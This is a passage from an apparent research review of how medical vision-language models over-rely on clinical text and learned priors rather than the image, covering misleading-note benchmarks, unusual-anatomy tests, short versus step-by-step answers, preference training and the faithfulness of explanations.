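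A second experiment added text that should hardly matter. The team had GPT-5 generate as many as five earlier reports, including ones on a knee X-ray, a brain MRI and a wrist ultrasound, and placed them before the current film and text. The reports were all normal if the film was abnormal, and all abnormal if it was normal. With five reports, LLaVA-1.5 fell from 79% to 66% and MedGemma 1.5 from 85% to 71%, while GPT-5 lost only 2 points and Gemini 3 Pro only 1. One of the five reports was a contradictory earlier chest X-ray, which is somewhat relevant, so the result is easiest to interpret for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The earlier reports barely affected their answers, though the current text swayed them almost everywhere.

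### Separating a pull towards the wrong answer from mere instability

Adding anything to a prompt can change the answer, so a test with misleading text needs a control, much as an erasure test does. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses the reliable version of each patient's text as the control in its benchmark of 240 chest films. For each film, a radiologist confirmed the finding, chose a plausible wrong alternative, and rewrote the text to point to that alternative, keeping details such as the side and severity.

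Ten models had to pick one of 12 findings and reply with a single letter. The main measure covers only the films that a model got right without any extra material:

switch-to-wrong rate = correct answers that became wrong / all correct answers on the film alone

A second measure, the context-aligned error rate, is the share of those switches in which the model chose the suggested alternative. The table gives averages over the ten models. Its difference column subtracts switches under reliable material from switches under misleading material, as the swap premium does for images.

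| Added material | Switched, reliable version | Switched, misleading version | Difference (points) | Misleading switches that landed on the suggested finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note on this film | 13.3% | 78.1% | 64.8 | 85.3% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 32.8 | 64.7% |
| Indication | 31.3% | 45.6% | 14.3 | 64.2% |
| Earlier film | 29.2% | 35.7% | 6.5 | 18.0% |
| Arrow drawn on the film | 42.4% | 61.7% | 19.3 | 16.5% |

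For every text except the note, the difference is much smaller than the raw switch rate. A genuine indication changed 31.3% of correct answers, so misleading content can explain less than a third of the 45.6% changed by the misleading indication. The reliable texts were real documents that did not always point to the finding on the film, which may explain some of the switches in the control. The note has the largest difference partly because its reliable version practically contains the answer.

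Misleading images had a different effect from misleading text. When the text changed an answer, the new answer was usually the specific finding it suggested. An arrow in the wrong place also changed many answers, but only 16.5% of those switched to the suggested finding, which is not far above the 9% or so expected by chance with 11 wrong options. Some of this contrast may come from the materials, because the team did not check how clearly the arrows or the other patients' films suggested the alternative.

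The models were also poor at reading these films. Without any added material they scored 8.3–35.8%, and guessing would score 8.3%. GPT-5.5 was right on 73 of the 240. Many of the answers that later switched must have been guesses, which are easy to change.

Lee and colleagues tried different instructions with GPT-5.5 on the 73 films it had read correctly. Naming the image as the primary evidence made no clear difference. Telling the model to prefer the image when the text disagrees with it reduced the rate of switched answers from 76.7% to 41.1% after a misleading note and from 54.8% to 37.0% after a misleading report. Restrepo and colleagues saw no meaningful change when they gave their models a similar instruction. Lee and colleagues did not repeat the runs with reliable text, so GPT-5.5 may have become better at spotting conflicts, or it may have stopped using the text even when it is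 reliable.

### Six fingers and one kidney

An expectation can also come entirely from training. Nearly every hand in a model's training images has five fingers, so a photograph of a six-fingered hand tests whether the model counts the fingers. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) collected 100 images of unusual anatomy, such as extra fingers, a heart pointing to the right, or two kidneys fused into one. They matched these with 100 images of ordinary anatomy and asked the same simple questions about both.

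The 25 models averaged 71% on ordinary anatomy and 28% on unusual anatomy. GPT-5 scored highest on the unusual images, at 43.9%, against 79.9% on the ordinary ones. Three medical students with little radiology experience averaged 83.0% and 91.2%, so most of the unusual features were visible in the images.

Most of the errors were answers a model would give if it expected normal anatomy. The models answered "five" for 74% of the hands and feet with extra digits and "two" for 96% of the fused kidneys. Telling the models that the image might show rare anatomy helped seven of the eight by 4 to 14 points and made the eighth worse. When allowed to answer "Unsure", the models did so for only 2.5% of the unusual images.

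The problem also affects the boxes a model draws around items in the image. The team asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to draw a box around every finger, kidney or other item in the counting questions. It drew the right number of boxes on 83.7% of the ordinary images and 9.9% of the unusual ones. On 73.6% of the unusual images, the number of boxes matched normal anatomy. A reader could easily take such boxes as evidence that the model had counted.

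#### Reversing the expectation

If a learned expectation causes these errors, the opposite expectation should cause the opposite errors. To test this, Mayer and colleagues told three models that the image probably showed unusual anatomy, named the answer that would follow, and asked them to answer differently only if the image gave direct evidence. The named answer was correct for the unusual images but wrong for the ordinary ones, so a model might have to count five fingers after reading that the answer was probably six.

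| Model | Unusual anatomy, neutral prompt | Unusual, reversed expectation | Ordinary anatomy, neutral prompt | Ordinary, reversed expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44% | 95% | 80% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 82% | 81% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41% | 50% | 67% | 57% |

The gap reversed for GPT-5 and Gemini, which now did far better on the unusual images than on the ordinary ones. For Llama, it only narrowed, from 26 points to 7.

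The higher score on the unusual images proves little, because the prompt gave away the correct answer. The ordinary images are a better test, because they showed familiar anatomy and GPT-5 had already answered 80% of the questions about them correctly. Adding one wrong sentence to the prompt nearly halved that score. This drop also makes it unlikely that the models simply cannot see the relevant structures. Poor vision could explain why a model fails to count six fingers, but it less easily explains why a model would miscount five fingers after counting them correctly.

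Mayer and colleagues conclude that the prompted expectation largely determines the answers. That is a bit strong, since GPT-5 and Gemini still did not follow it on more than 40% of the ordinary images. The experiment also cannot show where the failure occurs, because the sentence might affect how the model processes the image as well as how it chooses its answer.

#### When the question asks for a decision

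For 70 of the images, the researchers replaced the anatomical question with a clinical decision between two options. One question asked, based on a pregnancy ultrasound, whether one neonatal resuscitation team would be enough for the delivery. One team would not be enough for twins or triplets. These questions come closer to directive outputs than anything else in this section.

The pattern reversed again, with all three models doing better on unusual anatomy than on ordinary anatomy. GPT-5 was right on 88.6% of the unusual cases and 22.9% of the ordinary ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 80.0% and 42.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick on 77.1% and 20.0%. Always choosing the more cautious option would score 100% and 0%. The models' written reasoning suggested that they leaned toward that option, sometimes inventing findings to justify it. Averaged over the two groups, they scored between 49% and 61%, little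 better than the 50% from always choosing the cautious option.

So a model's learned expectations may favor normal anatomy when someone asks what is in the image and problems when someone asks what to do. An evaluator who had tested only the first kind of question would have predicted errors in the wrong direction for the second. The sample is small and the answers depend heavily on how the options are worded, but the difference is a good reason not to assume that results on findings apply to treatment instructions.

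### When following the text is good practice

A radiologist might object that these tests count against models something that doctors also do. Radiologists read the request before they read the film, and *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies of how this affects their reports. *Radiology reporting* describes an older experiment in which five experienced radiologists read the same plain films twice, five months apart. Their average accuracy was 77% without clinical information and 80% with it. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* reports that such information also substantially improved the accuracy of seven models, although it turned some correct diagnoses into wrong ones.

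The objection has some force. In the experiment by Restrepo and colleagues, GPT-5 was right 83% of the time from the text alone and 67% from the film alone. Suppose the text points to an abnormality but the model reads the film as normal. If the two are independent, the odds are about 5:1 for an abnormality from the text and 2:1 against it from the film, which combine to about 5:2 in favour. A reader this poor at interpreting films is right to follow a text that is usually reliable, and would do so in nearly every conflict, as GPT-5 did.

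This argument supports the model's arithmetic, but not its use for reading films. When a competent human reader would see that the image clearly contradicts the text, the clinician needs the model's answer to follow the image, however strong the expectation was. Fused kidneys occur in about 1 in 500 people, so it is reasonable to expect two separate kidneys before the scan. A clear image of a single fused kidney should easily outweigh those odds. If the film is hazy and could be read either way, the model should follow the history.

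*Diagnostic Performance of a Locally Deployed Vision Language Model* describes a 15-year-old boy with a history of injury whose MRI showed a tumour about 13 centimetres long. Across this and three other tumour cases with a history of trauma, four model setups almost always put a fracture or another injury first. The boy did have a fracture, because the cancer had weakened the bone, so the history was true and "fracture" was partly right. But a short answer of "fracture" would have left out the cancer.

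A fair test of this kind needs images that specialists can read confidently without any text. The unusual anatomy images come closest, judging by the students' scores. For MC-CXR, a second radiologist checked 51 of the films and confirmed the finding on 43, so most of those were readable too. Each image should be tested with both reliable and misleading text, because a model that ignores all text would do well on the misleading half but gain nothing from the reliable half. It would also help to give the misleading notes to radiologists. None of these studies did, so there is no human switch rate to compare with the models' 78.1%.

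## Whether short answers lean on priors more than reasoned ones

The models in *MC-CXR* answered with a single letter. Writing down what the film showed before answering might have helped them resist the misleading notes, but the benchmark did not test this.

Short answers could plausibly lean on priors either more or less than reasoned ones. A model that has to produce "Yes" as its first word never has to describe the costophrenic angle, so it can easily answer from the question alone. But a model that reasons in writing bases each new word on the words before it. If it starts by describing a sharp angle as blunted, the rest of its reasoning builds on that mistake, and the film may have less and less influence on the answer as the text grows.

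In the notation used for short answers earlier, the two cases are

direct answer: P(A | X_text, Z_vis)

reasoned answer: P(A | X_text, Z_vis, C)

where C is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. C depends on the image too, so the image can affect a reasoned answer both directly and through what the model wrote about it.

Studies of general-purpose models give some support to the idea of drift. They measured attention, the weight a language model gives each earlier token when it produces the next one. In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025), artificially lengthening the reasoning reduced attention to the image and increased attention to the instruction. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) reports that reasoning models give less attention to the image than the models they were built from. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal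 Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026), when the model wrote its final answer, less than 4% of its attention went to the image and most of the rest went to the reasoning.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. A radiologist who writes a conclusion from their notes isn't looking at the film at that moment either, but the conclusion still depends on the film if the notes do. *Seeing Through the Chain* also found that when the reasoning contained no invented content, the answer almost always contained none.

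### Short outputs, short computations and short training answers

People who discuss "short answers" often mix up three different things.

A model can write 500 words of reasoning before answering, and the software can hide them and show the reader only "Yes". Hiding the reasoning doesn't change what the answer depended on. An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it.

In a short computation, the model goes straight from the question to the answer. A short output often comes from a short computation, but not always. For example, the model in *MedLVR* (2026) takes extra reasoning steps in its internal vectors before it answers, without writing those steps as text.

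A model trained only on short answers, with thousands of pairs such as "Is there an effusion?" and "Yes", may have learned which answer usually goes with a question better than it learned the signs on the film. Asking it for a longer answer later doesn't undo that.

### Step-by-step answers were less accurate

Wu and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*. They gave seven models the questions from five medical benchmarks twice, asking once for a single word or phrase and once for step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer. The table shows average accuracy across the five benchmarks.

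| Model | Direct | Step by step | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4-Fast | 58.4% | 57.0% | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.4% | 59.1% | −3.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% | 46.2% | −4.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.2% | 58.2% | −5.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.1% | 67.0% | −5.1 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 70.4% | 61.9% | −8.5 |
| Hulu-Med-7B (medical) | 76.4% | 62.1% | −14.3 |

Direct answers were more accurate than reasoned ones in 34 of the 35 model-benchmark pairs. The exception was InternVL3 on PathVQA, where reasoning raised accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Reasoning improved Qwen3-VL's accuracy on five general benchmarks, which included science questions and diagrams, so the loss of accuracy seems to be specific to medical images.

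The two medical models lost the most when asked to reason, with Hulu-Med falling from 87.4% to 63.2% on SLAKE. They were probably trained heavily on short answers to this kind of question. If so, some of their loss may come from answering in a format they were trained on less, rather than from reasoning itself.

Higher accuracy doesn't mean better grounding in the image, though. Suppose 80 of 100 films show an effusion. When asked for a direct answer, a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.75 on films with fluid and 0.60 on films without it. If the software picks the more likely word, it always answers "Yes" and is right 80% of the time.

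Now suppose the same model describes the angle first. It writes "blunted" for 60% of the films with fluid and 10% of those without. It then answers "Yes" 95% of the time after "blunted" and 10% of the time otherwise. Overall, it answers "Yes" on 61% of the films with fluid and 18.5% of those without, for an accuracy of about 65%. The reasoned answers are 15 points less accurate than the short ones, but only the reasoned answers change with the film.

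### What happened when the image got worse

Wu and colleagues tested which kind of answer depended more on the image by gradually blurring the images in one benchmark, OmniMedVQA. The accuracy of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 fell faster with reasoning than with direct answers. Accuracy also fell further with reasoning when the team removed the image or replaced it with a black one. Direct answers stayed fairly accurate even then, which the paper calls "pseudo-robustness" because the answers may have come from the text.

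This is evidence that short answers lean on priors more than reasoned ones, but a model that has to describe a black image may also be more likely to detect that it is black and decline to answer. If refusals counted as wrong, they could explain part of the drop. Using another patient's image instead of a black one would have avoided this problem.

Wu and colleagues attribute their results to a "medical perception bottleneck". In their view, the models can reason well enough, but they describe subtle findings poorly and then reason from those descriptions. If so, help with perception should benefit reasoned answers more than direct ones. The researchers tested this on SLAKE by adding to the prompt the coordinates of the relevant region, a description of the image written by a stronger model, or both.

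| Model | Direct, no help | Reasoned, no help | Direct, both aids | Reasoned, both aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.91% | 66.16% | 84.35% | 84.45% |
| InternVL3-8B | 73.99% | 68.71% | 85.11% | 85.29% |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.00% | 75.77% | 85.57% | 85.77% |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.37% | 63.24% | 88.50% | 77.85% |

Reasoned answers gained 10.0 to 18.3 points, more than the 1.1 to 12.4 points for direct answers. The paper describes reasoning as matching or overtaking direct answers for three of the models, but the lead is at most 0.2 points, which is a tie.

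The larger gain doesn't prove much about perception either. A good description of the image turns a question about a scan into a question about a text. Any two methods would then end up with similar scores, and the one that started lower would gain more, whatever the reason for its lower score. The region alone is better evidence because it reveals less. It added 7.0 points to InternVL3's reasoned answers and 4.3 to its direct ones.

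Wrong regions and descriptions made the reasoned answers much worse. Wu and colleagues take this to confirm that reasoning depends on accurate grounding. It also shows that the models followed false text even when given the correct image, just as they followed misleading notes.

### Reasoning about a blank image

In *OpenMedReason*, every model wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers scored it separately from the answer. For each of 1,500 questions, a language model split a reference explanation into small claims of three types: what the image shows, general medical knowledge, and the steps from evidence to answer. The trace score combines how many of these claims the model's reasoning covers with how many of those it gets right:

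trace score = average over the three types of (share of claims covered × share of those that are correct)

The team then replaced every image with a blank one.

| Model | Accuracy, real → blank | Relative fall | Trace score, real → blank | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0% → 54.9% | 24% | 70.5 → 41.0 | 42% |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.7% → 50.4% | 25% | 70.9 → 44.2 | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.3% → 43.3% | 25% | 67.1 → 32.8 | 51% |
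| OctoMed 7B | 51.2% → 38.6% | 25% | 59.8 → 33.2 | 44% |
| The paper's own model | 78.5% → 58.9% | 25% | 77.8 → 54.3 | 30% |

Accuracy fell by about a quarter, while the trace score fell by 30–51%. The paper concludes that models sometimes recover the right answer from the text but cannot produce well-grounded reasoning without the image.

The inference is sound, but the two percentages exaggerate the contrast because guessing is much more likely to produce a correct multiple-choice answer than a correct explanation. If guessing scored 25%, correcting for chance as with the mirage score would increase the drops from about a quarter to 36–48%, close to those in the trace score. The benchmark also contains yes/no questions, so the guessing rate may be higher and the corrected drops larger. The averages also include questions the models got wrong, so they don't show how bad the reasoning was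 behind the answers that stayed right.

The breakdown by type of claim is more convincing. Scores for general knowledge fell by 19–26%, while scores for what the image shows fell by 41–76%. A model can learn from training that heart failure causes effusions, but it needs the film to identify which side the fluid is on.

Even so, the models kept a fair amount of their perception scores when the images were blank. Gemini 3 Flash scored 64.6 on claims about the image with the real images, and its score fell by 47.8%, to about 34, with blank ones. By the same calculation, the paper's own model scored about 39 with blank images and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 13. These points came from descriptions of findings that matched the reference, even though the blank images showed no findings.

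### Describing first and deciding afterwards

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, found that the prompt had a much larger effect. They covered the main lesion in 200 skin images and asked MedGemma-4B for a diagnosis. When asked directly, the model declined to give one in only 12% of cases and otherwise defaulted to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When told to describe the visible features before deciding, it declined in 72%.

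This result is not strong support for making models write more, because the direct answers were not short. They contained a diagnosis followed by an explanation, and for one photograph of a different disease the model cited a "pearly or waxy" lesion that was not there. The prompt mainly changed the order, putting the description first so that it could influence the diagnosis.

Wang and colleagues had no matched control with a covered patch elsewhere on the skin, so some of the extra refusals may be a reaction to the patch itself, which is hard to leave out of a description. They also measured 30–40% more attention to the image under the describe-first prompt, the opposite of the drift found with general-purpose models. Describing an image may keep a model's attention on it in a way that open-ended reasoning does not.

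Their study also helps locate the perception problem. On four skin datasets, MedGemma's image encoder, matching photographs to disease names on its own, was on average 10.3 points more accurate than the complete model. The information had reached the encoder, but the model lost some of it before producing an answer.

If short answers leave out some of what a model has taken from the image, a free description should contain more. In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) had four small models describe images in detail. GPT-5.1 then judged from each description alone whether the disease was present. The four tasks covered brain tumours, pneumonia, skin cancer and a type of breast cancer in tissue samples. Each task used 100 images, half of them showing the disease.

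The team mainly reports F1, which combines the share of diseased images found with the share of "yes" answers that are right. MedGemma's score on brain tumours rose only from 83 to 84, and the models stayed near chance on the breast cancer task. Gemma made the clearest gains, about 10 points on pneumonia and 23 on skin cancer, and reached 65 on both.

Those gains are less impressive than they sound. On a set that is half diseased, answering "yes" every time gives an F1 of 67, so Gemma's 65 could come from saying "yes" more often. MedGemma's F1 on pneumonia rose from 59 to 64, but about 70% of its answers were correct either way. Half of the description prompts also named the disease a physician would be looking for, which could explain some of the extra "yes" answers. On this evidence, asking for a description drew out little that the short answers had missed.

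### Training with and without reasoning

*Think Before You Locate* (Dukre, Kolli and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of training on short answers. The task was to draw a box around a target in a series of medical images, such as a nodule that had appeared since the previous scan. The score is the average intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted and correct boxes overlap divided by the total area the two boxes cover, on a scale from 0 to 100.

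One version of Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, learned only from the correct boxes. The other learned to write reasoning before each box, using explanations by a much larger model. The larger model had been given the correct box, so its explanations justify a known answer rather than record how anyone found it.

The team also forced the second version to answer immediately, or replaced its reasoning with text from a different task, to see whether it used its own reasoning. The table leaves out two of the eight tasks, on which the training made little difference.

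| Task | Trained on boxes only | Trained with reasoning | Same model, forced to answer at once | Same model, given mismatched reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a change, aligned scans | 66.8 | 82.9 | 82.2 | 65.2 |
| Find a change, unaligned scans | 66.6 | 81.3 | 80.9 | 80.2 |
| Track a structure | 58.3 | 64.8 | 55.3 | 46.7 |
| Match across views | 56.2 | 54.0 | 49.7 | 39.6 |
| Locate an image patch | 92.7 | 90.2 | 87.6 | 86.0 |
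| Locate a region from a reference | 72.9 | 69.7 | 66.4 | 56.9 |
| All eight tasks | 71.4 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 62.8 |

Training with reasoning raised the overall score by 3.56 points (95% interval 3.13 to 4.00). It helped most with finding changes and tracking structures, but hurt matching across views and locating patches or regions. Dukre and colleagues suggest that reasoning in words helps when the model has to compare images and adds little when it only has to match appearance. Matching across views also requires comparing images, so they leave the loss on that task unexplained.

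The third column of scores shows that on the two change-finding tasks, the model kept nearly all of its gain when it wrote no reasoning, so what it had learned from the explanations also helped its short answers. On tracking, the model scored below the one trained on boxes alone when it was forced to answer immediately, so writing out the reasoning mattered there. Short answers from a model trained with reasoning are therefore not equivalent to short answers from a model trained only on answers.

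The size of the gain on change-finding is doubtful because the model trained only on boxes may have been weak. An earlier model, also trained without reasoning, scored 83.3 and 83.7 on those two tasks, slightly above the reasoning version. The boxes-only and reasoning versions also differed in batch size and in how the team chose the final checkpoint, and the team trained each only once.

Mismatched reasoning lowered the overall score by 12.2 points although the images had not changed. The model's answer evidently follows the text before it, even when that text conflicts with the image. The drift argument depends on this mechanism, although reasoning borrowed from another task is a far more extreme error than a model would normally make. The result also doesn't show that the model's own reasoning describes how it found the box.

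With reinforcement learning, however, a small model answered multiple-choice questions more accurately without written reasoning than with it. In *Med-R1*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) rewarded the model only for the right letter and allowed no written reasoning. It averaged 72.5%, against 69.9% for a version that reasoned first. They measured accuracy, not use of the image.

### How preference training can teach brevity

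Many developers also train models on pairs of answers, a preferred one and a rejected one. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for this, the model learns to make the preferred answer more probable as a whole. If one answer says "left lung" and the other "right lung", nothing in the method singles out the word that matters. Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, examined where the reward ends up, using

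token reward = log(probability after training / probability before training)

The FIRE-MPO paper compares three methods of training the same starting model. Each trained version scored the same correct chest X-ray reports. The version trained with DPO gave the most reward to the medical words on 14% of the reports, the one trained with a variant that weights pairs by clinical importance did so on 27%, and the one trained with the paper's own method, FIRE-MPO, did so on 59%.

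These figures are win rates among three methods, so chance is 33.3%, and 14% means that DPO usually gave medical words less reward than the other methods did. On the other words, DPO had the highest win rate, at 36.2%. The test shows that DPO placed its reward poorly compared with the other methods, but it doesn't measure what share of that reward went to medical words.

Developers often build preference pairs by using a dataset's reference answer as the preferred one and the model's own output as the rejected one. References tend to be shorter than model outputs, so the model can meet the training objective by writing less. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues found that models trained with DPO on such pairs copied the length of the references without gaining medical accuracy, and some answers shrank to a single word.

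Two of their examples show that the length of an answer is a poor guide to whether it is correct. Before DPO, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B correctly answered that the costophrenic angles on a film were preserved and explained what that meant. After DPO, it wrongly answered "No". On another film, the model before DPO wrote several confident sentences describing consolidation in both lungs, though there was none. After DPO, it correctly answered "No".

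They also compared styles for the pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with the training method held fixed. Accuracy on SLAKE was 56.6% when the two answers differed in style, 62.1% when both were short and 63.6% when both kept the model's longer style. On VQA-RAD, the figures were 57.4%, 61.2% and 58.1%. Mixing styles gave the lowest accuracy on both benchmarks, while short pairs did better than longer ones only on VQA-RAD.

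### Has anyone varied length alone?

McLaughlin and colleagues came closest to testing whether short answers rely on priors more than reasoned ones. They asked the same four models the same questions with and without an instruction to answer in one word.

| Model | Correct, one word | Refused, one word | Correct, unrestricted | Refused, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 68% | 1% | 36% | 38% |
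| LLaVA | 58% | 0% | 17% | 72% |
| LLaVA-Med | 52% | 0% | 47% | 11% |
| Gemma | 45% | 22% | 45% | 20% |

The instruction appears to make MedGemma and LLaVA far more accurate, but most of the difference is in the refusals. Among the questions it answered, LLaVA was right on about 58% with the instruction and 61% without it. For Gemma and LLaVA-Med the two figures are also within about a point of each other. Only MedGemma did clearly better in one word, at 68% against 57%. (Each model chose which questions to refuse, so these comparisons are rough.)

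For a clinician, the most practical finding about brevity may be that the one-word format left the model no way to indicate uncertainty, and it answered anyway. It is unknown whether those answers depended less on the image, because the images never changed. The instruction also left no room for reasoning, so it reduced the model's computation as well as the length of its output.

Sorting existing answers by length doesn't isolate the effect of length either, because hard questions may produce longer answers. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of general VLMs, accuracy rose from 55.8% for the shortest fifth of answers to 58.9% for the middle fifth, then fell to 40.8% for the longest. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes the effect of length as "barely measured" in VLMs. Zafar and colleagues caution that their model CORAL gives direct answers because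 of its training data, and that this isn't a controlled test of whether reasoning is needed.

The table sets out what each comparison changed.

| Comparison | Output length | Reasoning before the answer | Training answers | Image changed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, direct or step by step | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, whole image |
| *OpenMedReason*, blank images | No | No | No | Yes, whole image |
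| Wang and colleagues, describe first | Not deliberately | Yes | No | Yes, lesion covered |
| McLaughlin and colleagues, one word or free | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Dukre and colleagues, two ways of training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dukre and colleagues, forced to answer at once | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lai and colleagues, two ways of training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues, style of pairs | Yes | Not controlled | Yes | No |
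| Gurram and colleagues, reasoning setting | No | Yes | No | Yes, lesion erased |

None of the comparisons varied answer length alone or focused on treatment instructions. Only the test in the last row changed the amount of reasoning, kept the form of the answer the same and removed just the lesion from the image. That test was small and found no clear effect.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), a text-only study, compares unrestricted answers, answers with one sentence of explanation, and bare answers. This separates the effect of shortening an explanation from the effect of omitting it. An evaluator could adapt the design to scans by running the swap and erasure tests on one model under three conditions: answering immediately, answering immediately and then explaining, and reasoning before giving a one-word answer. If answering immediately encourages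 guessing, the swap premium and the ESG should be about equal in the first two conditions and higher in the third. If the model relies less on the image as it reasons, both measures should be lowest in the third.

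## Checking whether an explanation matches the image

An evaluator can ask a model to explain even a short answer. The model may describe a finding or draw a box around it, and software can turn the model's internal values into a heatmap. An explanation can be true of the image without being what the answer depended on, and the reverse can also happen. Clinicians may miss this because, when the description fits the film or the box is on the lesion, they naturally assume that the answer was based on what was described or boxed.

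Suppose a model answers "pneumothorax present" and cites a thin line near the edge of the lung. A radiologist recognises the line as a fold of skin, which can look much like the edge of a collapsed lung. If the model would have answered "absent" without that line, its explanation is faithful, because it identifies what the answer depended on, but it is wrong about what the line shows.

An explanation can be true of the image but not faithful to how the model reached its answer. When Lotfinia and colleagues covered the heart with a black rectangle, Qwen almost always still reported that it was enlarged. If Qwen had explained its answers on the uncovered films by the width of the heart, a radiologist would have agreed, even though its answers hardly depended on the heart being visible.

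A radiologist can judge whether an explanation is true by looking at the image, but finding out what the answer depended on requires an experiment on the model.

### Descriptions that make no difference to the answer

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) looked for replies that describe the image but give the same answer when the image changes. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning, the same three models that later appear beside CORAL. Each model answered 400 questions twice, once with the right image and once with a random image from the same benchmark. Software counted a reply as describing the image if it used words such as "shows", "left" or "irregular" and added something not in the question.

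Suppose a model answers ten questions twice, once with the right image and once with a random one. It answers six correctly with the right image and five with the random one, and four of its answers change. Seven of its replies describe the image, but in four of those the answer stays the same when the image is swapped.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reliance score | Accuracy with the right image minus accuracy with a random one | 60% − 50% = 10 points |
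| Image sensitivity | Share of answers that change | 4/10 = 40% |
| Hallucinated visual reasoning rate | Share of all replies that describe the image and keep their answer | 4/10 = 40% |
| The same, among replies that describe the image | Share of those replies that keep their answer | 4/7 = 57% |

The three models scored as follows.

| Model | Accuracy | Visual reliance score | Image sensitivity | Hallucinated visual reasoning rate | Among replies that describe the image |
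|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.5% | 12.7 | 48.2% | 38% | 54.5% |
| Trained on text questions | 56.2% | 10.5 | 50.0% | 40% | 53.4% |
| Trained on image questions | 58.8% | 10.0 | 39.8% | 43% | 60.9% |

After training on image questions, accuracy went up by 2.3 points and image sensitivity went down by 8.4, and Zafar and colleagues conclude that rewarding only correct answers improves accuracy while it weakens grounding. (The group's blog post, Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, gives the 38–43% as a share of visual claims. It is a share of all replies. Among replies that describe the image, the figure is 53–61%.)

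The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is somewhat weak. The accuracy gain was 9 questions out of 400, and the visual reliance score barely changed. Image sensitivity clearly fell, but the paper's breakdown implies that about half of the fall came from fewer wrong answers changing into other wrong answers, which is hardly a loss of grounding.

The word "hallucinated" is also too strong, because a random image from the same benchmark can have the same right answer. A model that correctly reports no fracture on two normal films therefore adds to the rate. Lotfinia and colleagues had the same problem with their same-label swap, and an opposite-label swap would fix it here too.

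On the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD, the visual reliance score rose from 9 to 17 points after training on image questions, while image sensitivity fell from 43% to 29%. The paper suggests that better text shortcuts raised the score, but they cannot have done so, because a text shortcut gives the same answer with either image and adds nothing to the difference. More likely, the model changed its answers less often, but a larger share of the changes went from right to wrong, as they should when the image is wrong. The training may even have improved the model's use of the image on those 100 questions.

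One exchange in the paper shows the problem more clearly than the rates do. For the question of whether the liver is normal, the random image was a chest X-ray. The version trained on text questions wrote that a chest X-ray does not show the liver in detail. It then described the liver as normal in size and shape and answered that it was normal, as it had for the abdominal CT. A reader who saw only the first remark would have thought the model relied closely on the image.

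When a model gives the same answer for two different images, comparing its descriptions of them can show more than the answers alone. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) describes models that supported the same answer with contradictory descriptions of different images. Such a model has probably settled on the answer first and written a description to fit it. This was a qualitative observation, but anyone can repeat the check without knowing the right answer.

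### Asking the model to point

An explanation given as a box on the image is easier to score than one given as a sentence. The usual measure is again intersection over union (IoU), here on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose an expert's box around a lesion measures 100 by 100 pixels, or 10,000 pixels. A predicted box of the same size, placed 50 pixels too far to the right, overlaps it by 5,000 pixels. Together the boxes cover 15,000 pixels, so the IoU is 5,000/15,000, or 0.33. A predicted box of 200 by 200 pixels that contains the expert's whole box has an IoU of 10,000/40,000, or 0.25. The same position error lowers the IoU much more for small lesions. Shifting a box 10 pixels sideways gives an IoU of 0.82 if the box is 100 pixels wide and 0.33 if it is 20 pixels wide.

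In *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave models 418 requests such as "Locate the liver." Their baseline was a fixed box in the centre of the image. For requests that named a side, such as the left kidney, they also counted how often the model's box landed in the wrong half of the image.

| System | Mean IoU | Boxes with IoU of 0.5 or more | Boxes on the wrong side |
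|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.24 | 17.9% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.20 | 18.2% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.16 | 6.9% | 75.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.11 | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 0.07 | 2.6% | not given |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 0.05 | 0.0% | not given |
| Fixed centre box | 0.10 | 2.6% | not given |

GPT-5.5 scored more than twice as high as the centre box, so the paper understates its result by describing every model as at or barely above that baseline. Even so, GPT-5.5's boxes were rarely good. Its mean IoU was 0.438 on the largest quarter of the targets but 0.056 on the smallest quarter, and lesions are usually small targets.

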